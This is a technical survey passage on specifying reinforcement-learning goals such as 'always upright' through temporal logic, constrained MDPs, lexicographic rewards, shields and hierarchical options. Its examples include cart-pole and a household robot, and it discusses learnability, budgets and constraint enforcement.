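Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, turned this contrast into a general test. A way of scoring runs is learnable if, for every tolerance $\epsilon$, there is a horizon $H$ such that any two runs with the same first $H$ steps have scores within $\epsilon$ of each other. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the first 459 steps determine the return to within 1, out of a maximum of 100. G up fails the test because, for every $H$, it gives a score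 of 1 to a run that never falls and 0 to a run that first falls at step $H+1$. A way of scoring runs that fails the test may still be learnable, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The 2023 paper also applies the test to methods that approximate a formula with discounted rewards. The approximation is learnable for any fixed discount factors, but it matches the formula exactly only as they approach 1. For some of these methods, high enough discount factors give the best policy for the original formula, but how high they must be depends on the environment's unknown probabilities.

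### Letting the goal expire

Littman and colleagues had proposed changing the logic itself. In their *geometric linear temporal logic*, every temporal operator has a random lifetime. At each step, G stays in force with probability $\mu$ and expires with probability $1-\mu$. The agent succeeds if the pole hasn't fallen by the time the operator expires. With $\mu = 0.999$, this takes 1,000 steps on average. If the pole falls with probability $p$ at each step, the probability of success is

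$$\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu+\mu p}$$

which is 1 for $p = 0$ and 0.999 for $p$ of one in a million. A small error about $p$ now causes only a small error in the score, and the follow-up paper of 2023 proved that goals in this logic are learnable.

For a single "always", the new operator is equivalent to ordinary discounting. In standard pole balancing with a discount factor of $\mu$, the return multiplied by $1-\mu$ is this probability of success. The logic is more useful when a task has several parts. In one example, an agent on a grid must reach a red cell without touching a blue one, then go to a green cell. Blue cells partly block the way from red to green. The best policy goes around the blue cells to reach red, then straight through them to green, because the ban on blue ends once the agent reaches red. A plain reward would have to make both red and green attractive, and the agent might stop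 at either. Tracking progress through the formula as well as the agent's position turns the 25 grid cells into 98 states.

However, the new goal can rank policies differently from the original one. Suppose controller A has a 1% chance of dropping the pole on the first step and never drops it after that. Controller B has a one-in-a-million chance of dropping it at each step, forever.

| Controller | Probability of satisfying G up | With $\mu = 0.999$ | With $\mu = 0.99999$ |
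|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B | 0 | 0.999 | 0.91 |

Under the geometric goal, B is better until the average lifetime exceeds about 10,000 steps. To set $\mu$ high enough, the designer would have to know roughly how often B fails, which the agent can't learn from a limited number of tries. But an owner who will scrap the machine after a thousand steps may well want B.

### Assuming more about the environment

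A designer who wants to keep the original formula can rule out environments with arbitrarily rare events. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Brázdil and co-authors that has a guarantee if the user states the smallest transition probability. If no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, about 3,000 tries of an action in *g* will reveal its exit at least 95% of the time. Another algorithm, by Fu and Topcu, needs as input the time the environment takes to settle into a steady state.

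*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses a related quantity, the *ε-recurrence time*, which is roughly how long a run must be to show, with high probability, the behaviour that an infinite run would keep repeating. The number of samples the algorithm needs grows polynomially with this time, the numbers of states and actions, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$. In the mirror-image environments, the agent stays in *g* for $1/p$ steps on average, so the designer can't put an upper limit on the recurrence time without knowing a lower limit on $p$.

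How far we can trust such a guarantee depends on where the assumption comes from. The rules of a dice game give the exact probabilities. In a chemical plant, the smallest relevant probability may belong to a fault that nobody has seen yet, and the guarantee fails if its true probability is below the assumed minimum. Ashok and co-authors avoid such an assumption by giving a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm runs for a set time and returns a policy with a bound on how far it may be from the best, but that bound can be 1, which is uninformative.

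### Restarting the goal without resetting the environment

The methods so far either change the goal or need extra knowledge, and many algorithms for temporal logic also rely on regular resets. Kazemi and colleagues instead accept only *absolute liveness* goals, so that an agent can learn from one unbroken run. A goal is in this class if some run satisfies it and adding any finite beginning to a satisfying run gives another satisfying run. In symbols, a satisfiable formula $\varphi$ qualifies if it is equivalent to F $\varphi$.

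F G up is an absolute liveness property, since a pole that eventually stays up for good still does so if a hundred falls come first. Some liveness properties aren't absolute, such as "either *a* is true at the first step, or *b* is true eventually". A run that satisfies this only through its first step no longer satisfies it if a step with neither *a* nor *b* is added in front. Absolute liveness suits average reward because adding a finite beginning doesn't change a long-run average either.

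To turn the goal into a reward, Kazemi and colleagues start from an automaton that recognises satisfying runs. The one for F G up has two states, "waiting" and "holding". In "waiting", the pole may do anything. At some point the agent guesses that the pole will stay up from then on, and the automaton moves to "holding". The guess was wrong if the pole later falls. Every upright step in "holding" is an *accepting transition*, and a run satisfies the goal if it can make infinitely many of them.

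Such a bet can trap an agent even when its environment has no traps. For example, the automaton for the goal "eventually *a* for good, or eventually not-*a* for good" has a separate accepting state for each option, and an agent that enters one can never reach the other. Differential Q-learning, which Kazemi and colleagues use, then loses its guarantee because the agent can't get from every combined state of environment and automaton to every other.

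They solve this by giving the agent an extra action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the environment alone. A fallen pole stays down, and the agent has to swing it back up. The rewards are:

- +1 for each accepting transition
- a negative number $c$ for each reset of the automaton
- 0 for everything else

If the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other, it can now do the same in the combined system. To do so, it returns the environment to its starting state, resets the automaton, and goes to the target state from there.

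The penalty $c$ has to be large enough to stop the agent from resetting forever. A policy that eventually stops resetting has an average reward of at least 0. A policy that resets on a fraction $f$ of its steps has an average of at most $fc + (1-f)$. Let $f_{\min}$ be the smallest such fraction among policies that never stop resetting. If $c$ is below $-1/f_{\min}$, these policies all have negative averages, so none is optimal. An optimal policy with a positive average therefore resets only finitely often and keeps making accepting transitions afterwards. The part of the run after the last reset satisfies the goal, so by absolute liveness the whole run does too. If the best average is 0, no policy could have satisfied the goal.

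Differential Q-learning then converges to a policy with the highest possible chance of satisfying the goal, which under these assumptions is always 0 or 1. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because convergence has no deadline. The designer can't calculate $f_{\min}$ without knowing the environment, so they have to guess $c$. The result applies only to policies that choose a fixed action in each combined state. An agent that holds the pole up for one step and resets, then for two steps and resets, then for three, and so on, has the same average reward as one that never resets, but it violates F G up.

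### Experiments without resets

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, by Hahn and co-authors and by Bozkurt and co-authors, that translate formulas into discounted rewards. None of the methods used episodic resets. For each method and task, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained with each for 10 million steps. On many tasks, no combination worked for the earlier methods. On every task, some combinations for the new method produced a policy that succeeds with probability 1, though others failed.

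When the two earlier methods were allowed resets and all three were tuned by hand, learning times were comparable overall. On the task *frozenSmall*, the new method took 1 second and the others took 20 and 10. On *doublegrid*, it took 16 seconds and the others took about 3. A penalty of −1 was enough on eight of the ten tasks, but one needed −2 and another −150. The problems were small, with 4 to 2,592 environment states and values stored in a table. A model checker, a program that analyses the complete environment, confirmed that the policies were optimal. An agent without access to the environment's probabilities couldn't have confirmed this itself.

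An extension of the method can also maximise an ordinary reward among the policies that satisfy the goal. The goal and the reward can conflict. Suppose an agent must visit state *a* infinitely often but receives +1 per step for staying in another state. If it stays for $k$ rewarded steps between visits, its average reward per step is $k/(k+2)$, which approaches 1 as the visits become rarer. In the extended method, a random signal occasionally lowers the agent's reward until it makes an accepting transition. On seven small tasks, the learned policies satisfied the goal with probability 1 and earned close to the best possible reward.

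### Why "always upright" is left out

This method works with F G up, because no finite record can violate it, but not with G up, which a single fall violates. Kazemi and colleagues note that any satisfiable formula $\varphi$ has an absolute-liveness counterpart, F $\varphi$. For G up, that counterpart is F G up, which is a weaker goal. The method therefore covers the goal of recovering and then holding the pole up, but not the goal of never dropping it.

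This restriction makes it possible to learn in a single run. Differential Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, including pushes that drop the pole. If someone turns exploration off once the agent has a good policy, all the earlier falls belong to a finite beginning of the run and don't affect whether F G up holds, whereas a single fall in training makes G up false for the whole run.

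The agent must also be able to undo its mistakes. It plausibly can in Jiang and colleagues' cart-pole task, but not with a machine that can break permanently. Kazemi and colleagues relax this condition slightly for goals such as G F up (up again and again), but they still exclude a breakdown that the agent could have avoided.

Le and colleagues' translation covers G up, and they give an algorithm that learns it in the limit. In round $k$, the algorithm solves a discounted problem on a simulator, with a discount factor of $1-1/k$, a tolerance of $1/k$ and an error probability of at most $1/k^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onward every policy is optimal, though nobody can tell when that round has come. Until then, the agent can drop the simulated pole as often as it needs to, but an agent that learns on a real pole fails at G up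 the first time it drops the pole.

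## Should avoidance be a penalty or a separate constraint?

Suppose the cart must also carry loads along the track, and it earns more reward when it drives fast, but speed makes a fall more likely. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each fall, which means deciding how many loads a fall is worth. Alternatively, the designer can leave the reward alone and set a separate limit on falls.

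### A reward, a cost and a budget

The standard model for a separate limit is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It has states, actions and transition probabilities like any other task, but two kinds of feedback. The reward measures how well the work is going. The *cost* measures what the designer wants to limit, for instance 1 for a fall and 0 for every other step. If $V_r(\pi)$ is the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ over its run, $V_c(\pi)$ its expected cost and $d$ the *budget*, the problem is

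$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le d$$

Both quantities can be discounted returns or long-run averages, and a task can have several costs, each with its own budget.

A common way to solve the problem is to fold the constraint into the objective. The result is called the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The *multiplier* $\lambda$ is a number that is never negative. The method repeats four steps:

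1. Fix $\lambda$, starting from 0.
2. Train the agent in the ordinary way on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
3. Run the resulting policy and measure its cost.
4. If the cost is over budget, raise $\lambda$ in proportion to the excess. If it is under budget, lower $\lambda$ in proportion to the slack, but not below 0.

Suppose fast driving earns 2 per step and causes a fall on 3% of steps, while slow driving earns 1 and causes a fall on 1%. The pole is set upright after each fall, and the budget allows falls on 2% of steps. With $\lambda = 0$ the agent drives fast and exceeds the budget by 0.01. If each round adds 1,500 times the excess to $\lambda$, it rises to 15, then 30, 45 and 60. At 60, fast driving is worth $2 - 0.03 \times 60 = 0.2$ per step and slow driving 0.4, so the agent slows down. This puts it 0.01 under budget, so $\lambda$ drops back to 45 and the agent speeds up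 again. From then on it alternates between fast and slow rounds, averaging falls on 2% of steps and a reward of 1.5 per step, the best that the budget allows.

Step 2 is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of $\lambda$ per fall, so the method amounts to a search for the right $\lambda$. The designer only has to state how many falls are acceptable, and the search finds the $\lambda$ that keeps the agent within that budget. If the track becomes more slippery, the designer can keep the same budget and let the search find a new $\lambda$.

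No fixed penalty would have produced this result. With a penalty below 50, the agent always drives fast and exceeds the budget. With a penalty above 50, it always drives slowly and leaves half the budget unused. At exactly 50, it is indifferent between the two speeds. The same indifference arises in Massiani and colleagues' example of an action that the rules allow 10% of the time.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example resembling a maintenance goal. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much time as possible at a base between them. It may stay in a region, but it has to leave the base after one step. Choosing at random between the two available moves meets the requirement exactly. Suppose a designer instead sets the reward for each step at the base to 1 and looks for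 region rewards that would meet the requirement. If both region rewards are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. If one is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent settles in that region for good. If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same.

They include the current multipliers in the agent's state and keep updating them after training. A region's multiplier rises while the agent neglects that region, so it records the shortfall. They proved that, under standard assumptions, the agent meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1, and its average reward is close to the best possible. In a test with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. But the designer can't stop the updates and keep the latest policy, because that policy may only stay in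 one region.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, traces the difficulty to randomness. An ordinary task always has a best policy that never randomises, but in some constrained tasks every best policy does, so even the correct multiplier is not enough to identify the right policy. In a small simulation, updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, as most papers do, made the policy swing between its extremes indefinitely. With the speeds reversed, the policy slowly settled at its best value, but the multiplier did not settle. Szepesvári also observes that randomisation is hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where people will want an explanation for each decision.

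### What a budget permits over a long life

Suppose now that nobody sets the pole upright again, and that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling at each step. The chance of a fall is 63% within 10,000 steps and over 99% within 50,000. At 50 steps per second, 50,000 steps take less than 17 minutes.

Whether this policy is acceptable depends on what the designer limits. The table shows four possible quantities, each with a limit of 0.01.

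| Limited quantity | Value for this policy | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted number of falls, at 0.99 | 0.0099 | yes |
| Falls per step in the long run | 0 | yes |
| Expected share of time with the pole down | 1 | no |
| Chance of ever falling | 1 | no |

The discounted limit fails because it gives almost no weight to most of the run. At a discount factor of 0.99, a fall 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so a policy that is certain to drop the pole at that step uses less than half a percent of the budget.

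A limit on falls per step works well when someone repairs the system after each fall. The operator can work out the repair bill from the rate, and the limit means the same thing on the first day as in the tenth year. The limit is useless for a permanent failure, because one fall in an endless run averages out to zero. Counting 1 for every step on which the pole is down solves this, because the long-run average then equals the chance of ever falling.

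A limit on the chance of ever falling is the strictest of these. Over an endless run, it rules out any constant risk per step, however small. The risk has to shrink fast enough that its sum over all future steps stays at about 0.01. A designer who cares only about the first 10,000 steps can allow a constant risk of about one in a million per step.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a way to enforce such a limit over $T$ steps with an ordinary expected cost. To keep the chance of entering an unsafe state below 1%, it is enough to keep the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.01, since every unsafe run has at least one. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a run with 100 unsafe steps counts 100 times. Discounting introduces an error by giving later unsafe steps less weight. The designer can remove the error by shrinking the budget as if every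 unsafe step had the weight of the last one. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, this correction makes the allowance per step about 2,300 times smaller, so an agent would have trouble measuring whether it meets the limit.

A limit on expected cost also allows some episodes to exceed it if others stay far enough below it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), one action brings a unit of reward and a unit of damage, and the other prevents any further reward or damage. If expected damage may not exceed 5, the agent can maximize its expected reward by taking the damaging action with probability 5/6 at each step. It then does no damage in 17% of episodes and more than 10 units in 13%. If damage may not exceed 5 in any episode, the agent does best by taking the damaging action exactly five times, which earns the same expected reward. *A Survey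 of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this stricter kind of limit, which must hold with probability 1, separately from limits on expected cost. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also considers limits on the cost of each step. These limits must hold even during training, and researchers use them for planetary exploration and healthcare.

Szepesvári gives a two-state example in which whether a move is allowed in a given state depends on how likely the agent was to start in each state. An agent that always starts in the left-hand state must never make a certain rewarding move, because the move would break the constraint. If it starts there only 60% of the time, it may make the move in two cases out of three, because starts in the other state exceed what the constraint requires and make up for the shortfall.

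### Learning to respect a long-run limit

Agents in continuing tasks have to learn about the limit in one unbroken run. Over $T$ steps, researchers measure the *regret*, which is the total reward lost compared with the best policy that respects the limit, and the *violation*, which is the total amount by which the agent exceeds the limit. If both totals grow more slowly than $T$, the average loss and excess per step shrink towards zero.

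*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proved that a search over multipliers finds the correct best score in a broader class of environments than before, one where the agent can get from any state to any other, except for some states that it leaves for good whatever it does. The paper's algorithm keeps both totals to the order of $T^{2/3}$. A few months later, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) reduced this to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, for tasks small enough to store in a table. Ignoring constants and those factors, a million steps give totals of about 1,000 instead of 10,000.

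The newer algorithm drops the multiplier, because changing it changes the reward and so disturbs the agent's value estimates. The agent instead observes $z$, its total violation so far, and loses reward when an action raises it. A function $\Phi$ sets the size of this loss. It is zero while the agent is within its limit, then curves upwards, and becomes a straight line once the violation is large. The agent receives

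$$r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z')$$

where $z'$ is the total after the action. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the ordinary total reward minus $\Phi$ of the final violation. The penalty for a further fall therefore depends on how far over the limit the agent already is, as it does with Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' multipliers. The straight line keeps the penalty for a single step from growing without limit.

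Both papers count violation as a running total, so a long careful period can offset many later falls. The designer must also know the margin by which some policy can beat the limit. The newer algorithm is efficient only in the theoretical sense, because its number of operations grows with $T^{5/2}$. For ten states, two actions and a million steps, it needs about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, ignoring constants.

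Neither result covers a machine that can break permanently but doesn't have to. For such a machine, it is unclear whether searching over multipliers still finds the right score among policies that use only the current state. The share of time spent broken is a suitable quantity to limit, but these algorithms are not guaranteed to learn to limit it.

### Can one reward express "never, whatever the gain"?

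Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. A designer may want the cart never to hit a person, no matter how much reward it could get by doing so. This goal seems to be a counterexample.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves exactly which goals fit the hypothesis. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between *prospects*, where a prospect assigns probabilities to possible histories of the agent. A reward and a discount factor for each transition can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

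| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. |
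| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two prospects multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. |

Continuity rules out giving collision avoidance absolute priority. Let A be fast work without a collision, B slow work without a collision, and C a collision. The designer prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some probability of collision at which the designer would be indifferent between B and a gamble that yields C with that probability and A otherwise. If no gain justifies any risk of collision, no such probability exists, because the gamble is worse than B at every probability above zero and better than B at zero.

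*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) turns this into an axiom called "Safety First". It proves that an agent with such preferences needs two numbers. The agent first compares the probability of staying safe, and considers the reward only when those probabilities are equal. This is a *lexicographic* order, like the order of words in a dictionary. Suitably discounted tasks of this kind, like ordinary ones, have a non-random policy that is best from every starting state, whereas constrained tasks may have no such policy.

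A constraint with a positive budget doesn't express "never" either. In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, a penalty or a positive budget can produce a shortcut through a danger zone, while a budget of zero or the lexicographic order produces the safe detour. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can also break independence. If the budget is a 1% chance of failure, a policy with a 1% chance and a reward of 10 beats one with a 2% chance and a reward of 20, because the second is over budget. If each policy is then mixed half and half with one that never fails and earns nothing, the first mixture has a 0.5% chance of failure and earns 5, and the second has a 1% chance and earns 10. Both mixtures are within budget, so the second is now preferred.

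Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to other axioms. Completeness requires a designer to rank everything, although some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable. Independence excludes some risk-sensitive goals. They would keep rewards, but they urge researchers to know what they give up by writing a goal as a reward, and to consider other forms such as constraints and logical formulas. Abel also co-wrote *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, and the two papers agree on the mathematics. They differ mainly in how far they treat the axioms as a standard that goals should meet.

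Defenders of a single reward can reply that a large finite penalty is enough in practice. Suppose the designer has a finite list of policies. Let $G$ be the largest difference in reward between any two of them, and $\Delta$ the smallest nonzero difference in their chances of failure. Any penalty for failure above $G/\Delta$ ranks the policies by safety first and reward second. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves a related result for constraints. If the agent tracks its accumulated cost and receives a penalty in runs that exceed the budget, every optimal policy meets the limit on expected cost once the penalty is above a finite bound.

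This reply works for a particular machine that the designer understands well. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But the required penalty differs between environments and depends on the rarest risks. A designer who doesn't know about a one-in-a-million fault can't calculate the right penalty, and an agent that has never encountered the fault gains nothing from it.

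Absolute priority also has a drawback. If a gust of wind can always topple the pole, every policy carries some risk. A lexicographic agent would then give up nearly all its work to reduce the chance of a fall from 1% to 0.9999%. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals which permit no trade-off may be uncommon in practice. For most equipment, an owner probably wants a limit on the risk of failure, and should reserve absolute priority for the few outcomes that no amount of work could justify.

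### Shields

A penalty, a budget and a lexicographic order all rank finished policies, so none of them stops an agent from failing while it learns. The Lagrangian method, for example, raises its multiplier only after the agent has exceeded its budget. A *shield* works on individual actions instead. It sits between the agent and the environment and blocks unsafe actions, or makes them less likely, before the agent takes them.

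For a goal such as G up (always upright), a designer can build a classical shield from a model of the environment:

1. Mark every state in which the pole is down.
2. Block every action that has any chance of leading to a marked state.
3. Mark every state that has no unblocked action left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The unmarked states form the safe set. A state in which the pole is falling too fast to save is marked, so it is outside that set. For goals that depend on the past, the designer first combines the environment with an automaton that tracks the formula, as in a reward machine.

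An agent that starts in the safe set and takes only unblocked actions never violates the goal. This guarantee holds from the first step of training because it doesn't depend on the agent's estimates. Szepesvári notes that the agent can treat the environment and the filter together as a new environment and concentrate on reward. The difficult part is then designing the filter.

The guarantee holds only if the model includes every transition that can happen, although it doesn't need their probabilities. If the model omits a gust that can topple the pole, the shield will allow actions that are unsafe in a gust. But if a gust can topple the pole from any state, including it makes the procedure mark every state, which leaves no action to allow. The designer must then accept some level of risk and block only the actions that exceed it.

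### Shielding and reward shaping on the pole

Jiang and colleagues compared a shield with *reward shaping* on their continuing cart pole, which has no endings and no resets. Reward shaping adds hints to the reward and leaves every action available. Their hint is based on a score $\Phi$ for each state and action, which is 1 where the model predicts no violation and decreases as the predicted state gets further from the permitted range. At each step, the agent receives the change in this score as extra reward. These changes largely cancel over a long run, so they don't affect the average reward of the best policy. Jiang and colleagues prove that the original best policy can still be recovered even if the hint is wrong.

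Both methods used the same safety rule, which required the cart to stay within a given distance of the centre but didn't restrict the pole's angle. The agent had no full model of the motion, so the shield predicted the cart's next position from its current position and velocity. If the predicted position was out of range, the shield blocked the push in that direction. The prediction was the same for either push, so the shield acted only when the cart was already predicted to leave the range on the next step. It could steer the cart back, but it couldn't guarantee that the cart would stay in range, as a classical shield can.

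With the accurate range of 2.4 units either side of the centre, shielding and shaping both greatly improved on the average-reward baseline. Both still helped when given an inaccurate range of 2 units, but the shield then blocked useful moves and earned a lower average reward than shaping.

The same pattern appeared in a simulated cleaning task with the rule "always stay in the kitchen". When only the kitchen got dirty, the shielded robot performed well from the start, and the shaped robot soon caught up. When parts of the corridor also got dirty, the shielded robot did better at first but never discovered the dirt outside the kitchen, while the shaped robot learned to sweep both areas.

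These tasks favour shaping because the agent loses only some reward when it breaks the rule, so a shaped agent can leave the track as often as it needs to while it learns. If leaving the track destroyed the cart, losing some reward to an overcautious shield could be reasonable. The inaccurate range on the pole task was also too narrow, which made the shield overcautious. If the range had been 3 units, the shield would have let the cart roll past the real limit of 2.4 without blocking a single push.

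## How do options from hierarchical reinforcement learning carry these goals?

The shield on the pole checked one push at a time. People usually give instructions in larger units, such as "take the laundry upstairs" or "keep an eye on the soup". Hierarchical reinforcement learning provides such units, called *options*. An option is a skill that runs for many steps and has its own rules for starting and stopping. A designer can use those rules to say what an agent should reach, maintain and avoid.

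### Starting set, policy and stopping rule

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option by three parts:

- The **starting set** $I$ contains the states in which the agent may choose the option.
- The **policy** $\pi$ picks actions while the option runs.
- The **stopping rule** $\beta$ gives, for each state $s$, the probability $\beta(s)$ that the option ends when the agent arrives there.

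One of their examples is a robot that docks with its battery charger. The docking option can start only where the charger is in sight, and it ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. The designer therefore has to write a docking policy only for places where the charger is visible. An ordinary action also counts as an option. It can start wherever the action is available, and it always ends after one step.

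An agent that chooses among options makes a new decision only when the current option ends, which may be after 3 steps or after 300. Mathematicians call a problem with decisions of varying length a *semi-Markov decision process*. Q-learning needs only a small change to handle it. Suppose option $o$ starts in state $s$, runs for $k$ steps, collects a discounted reward of $r$ on the way and ends in state $s'$. The agent then updates its estimate by

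$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma^{k}\max_{o'}Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\Big]$$

where $\gamma^k$ takes the place of $\gamma$ because $k$ steps have passed.

Sutton and colleagues showed the benefit on a grid of four rooms, with eight options that each lead from a room to one of its doorways. When the goal was a doorway, a planner using these options had accurate values for every cell after two rounds of calculation, while a planner using single moves had them only for cells within two moves of the goal. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not fully solve the task, because none of them stops there.

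### Three goals for a household robot

An achievement goal fits into an option's stopping rule, which ends the option when the condition becomes true. A maintenance goal has no point of completion, so its option starts while the condition holds and runs until the condition is lost or the agent interrupts it for something else. An anti-goal can remove dangerous states from an option's starting set or stop the option when danger is near.

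Suppose a household robot has to deliver laundry, keep a pan of soup between 85 and 95 °C, and never fall down the stairs. A designer might begin with these options:

| Option | May start when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver laundry | the robot has the basket and is over a metre from the stairs | the basket is in the laundry room, or the stairs are within a metre |
| Tend soup | the robot is at the hob and the soup is at 85–95 °C | the soup leaves that range, or the agent switches to another option |
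| Back away | the stairs are within a metre | the stairs are over a metre away |

This set of options doesn't cover every state. If the soup reaches 96 °C, *Tend soup* ends and no other option can start, so the designer has to add *Rescue soup*, which starts outside the range and ends inside it, like the recovery goals of agent programming. After a delivery, the robot is in the laundry room with empty hands, and *Tend soup* can start only at the hob, so the robot also needs *Go to kitchen*. In general, every state in which an option can end must be in the starting set of at least one option. Sutton and colleagues specify that, in a sequence, the agent skips option *b* if option *a* ends outside *b*'s starting set.

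Even when every option ends where another can start, the robot can go back and forth forever. *Back away* may leave it just over a metre from the stairs with the basket in its hands, where *Deliver laundry* can start again and take the same route back to the stairs. Ending an option also doesn't stop a moving robot immediately, so the one-metre limit has to be longer than the robot's braking distance for the option to end while the robot is still in the safe set.

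The robot runs one option at a time, and a maintenance option works only while it is running, so nobody tends the soup while the robot delivers laundry. The maintenance goal still applies during that time. To meet it all day, the designer has to write it into the other options too, for instance by ending *Deliver laundry* when a thermometer in the pan reads 93 °C. That works only if the robot can get back to the hob before the soup warms by another two degrees.

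*Tend soup* also needs a way to end when nothing has gone wrong. Sutton and colleagues provide one, called *interruption*. At every step, the agent compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again, and it stops the option if choosing again is better. They proved that this never lowers the return, and raises it from any state where an interruption might follow. In one test, an agent travelled between landmarks using options that each ended at one. It needed 600 steps if it finished every option and 474 if it could interrupt them, compared with 425 for the best possible route.

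An agent can switch options early when their starting sets overlap. In another test, one option moved a mass from position 0 to rest at position 1, and a second moved it to rest at position 2 from anywhere beyond 0.5. An agent that finished the first option had to brake almost to a standstill at position 1, and the whole trip took over 200 steps, compared with 121 when the agent could interrupt the first option.

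### When an option fails and the task goes on

Failure can end an option without ending the task. Suppose the pole-balancing agent has two options. *Balance* runs until the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, and *Swing up* runs until the pole is upright again. The agent gets +1 for each upright step, the discount factor is 0.99, and *Swing up* takes 60 steps.

If the pole stays up for good after the swing, the state just after a fall is worth $0.99^{60} \times 100$, or about 55. In the episodic task it is worth 0. A fall therefore reduces the value by about 45 instead of 100, because *Swing up* can start where *Balance* ended. If the fall breaks the hinge, *Swing up* no longer works and the state is worth 0, even though *Balance* ended in the same way. How strongly the end of an option deters the agent depends on which options can start there and how well they work.

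The designer therefore has to choose how to train *Balance*. If *Balance* learns from the return of the whole task, it may learn to risk a fall when recovering loses little return. If it trains alone, with each fall ending the episode, the sign of the reward matters again, because a reward of −1 per step would teach it to drop the pole.

### Passing limits between levels

An agent with options picks the next option, and that option's policy determines the actions. Researchers have addressed safety at different points in this process.

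Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, built avoidance into the option's policy. They started from the option-critic method, which learns the policies and stopping rules of options along with the choice between them. They added a penalty to the expected return, weighted by $\psi$, on the variance of the agent's prediction errors. In their version of the four rooms, a patch of slippery cells gave random rewards between −15 and 15, with an average of 0, the same as for normal cells. The agent with the penalty went around the patch, while the ordinary agent took the shortest route through it. On cart-pole with four options, a $\psi$ of 0.25 made returns less variable and learning faster. But the right weight varied widely between tasks. In the video game Q\*bert, the same weight cut the average score from 16,881 to 298.

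Variance is an imperfect measure of danger. A cell that always gave a loss of 15 would have no variance once the agent had learned to expect the loss, so the penalty would do nothing more to discourage the agent from entering. The penalty also directly affects only one of an option's three parts, its internal policy. Jain and colleagues assume that every option can start anywhere, and they derive that the penalty doesn't change the update for the stopping rule.

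In Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, safety comes from switching between options. Their method can be read as a pair:

| Option | May start when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Task | no constraint is violated | any constraint is violated |
| Recovery | at least one constraint is violated | no constraint is violated |

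Each option ends exactly where the other can start, so there are no gaps between them. But if this definition is followed literally, the switch comes too late for some dangers. In the paper's driving tests, a collision ends the episode, so the agent has no chance to recover. The experiments therefore use proactive rather than reactive maintenance, building on an earlier algorithm, Recovery RL, which hands control to a recovery policy as soon as a learned critic predicts too much risk.

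Zhou and colleagues also change how both policies learn. They want to limit the expected violations from every state and action the policy reaches, because a policy can meet a limit on the average and still behave dangerously in rare situations. During training they multiply the reward part of each update by $e^{-\kappa q}$, where $q$ is the predicted total of future violations and $\kappa$ is a constant. With $\kappa = 3$ and $q = 0.5$, the reward part has 22% of its usual weight. The parts of the update that reduce risk grow as the predicted risk grows.

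On a simulated four-legged robot that had to avoid obstacles without collapsing, this cut collisions by 33% and reward by 5% compared with Recovery RL. The recovery policy ran into obstacles if it put too much weight on staying upright, and tended to collapse in front of them if it put too little. In the driving simulator, collisions fell from 0.24 to 0.078 and lane violations from 33 to 13. Reward there fell by a third, from 125 to 83, which is more than the "small decrease" the paper describes, and each method had only three training runs. On recordings of real driving, a variant reduced the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38%.

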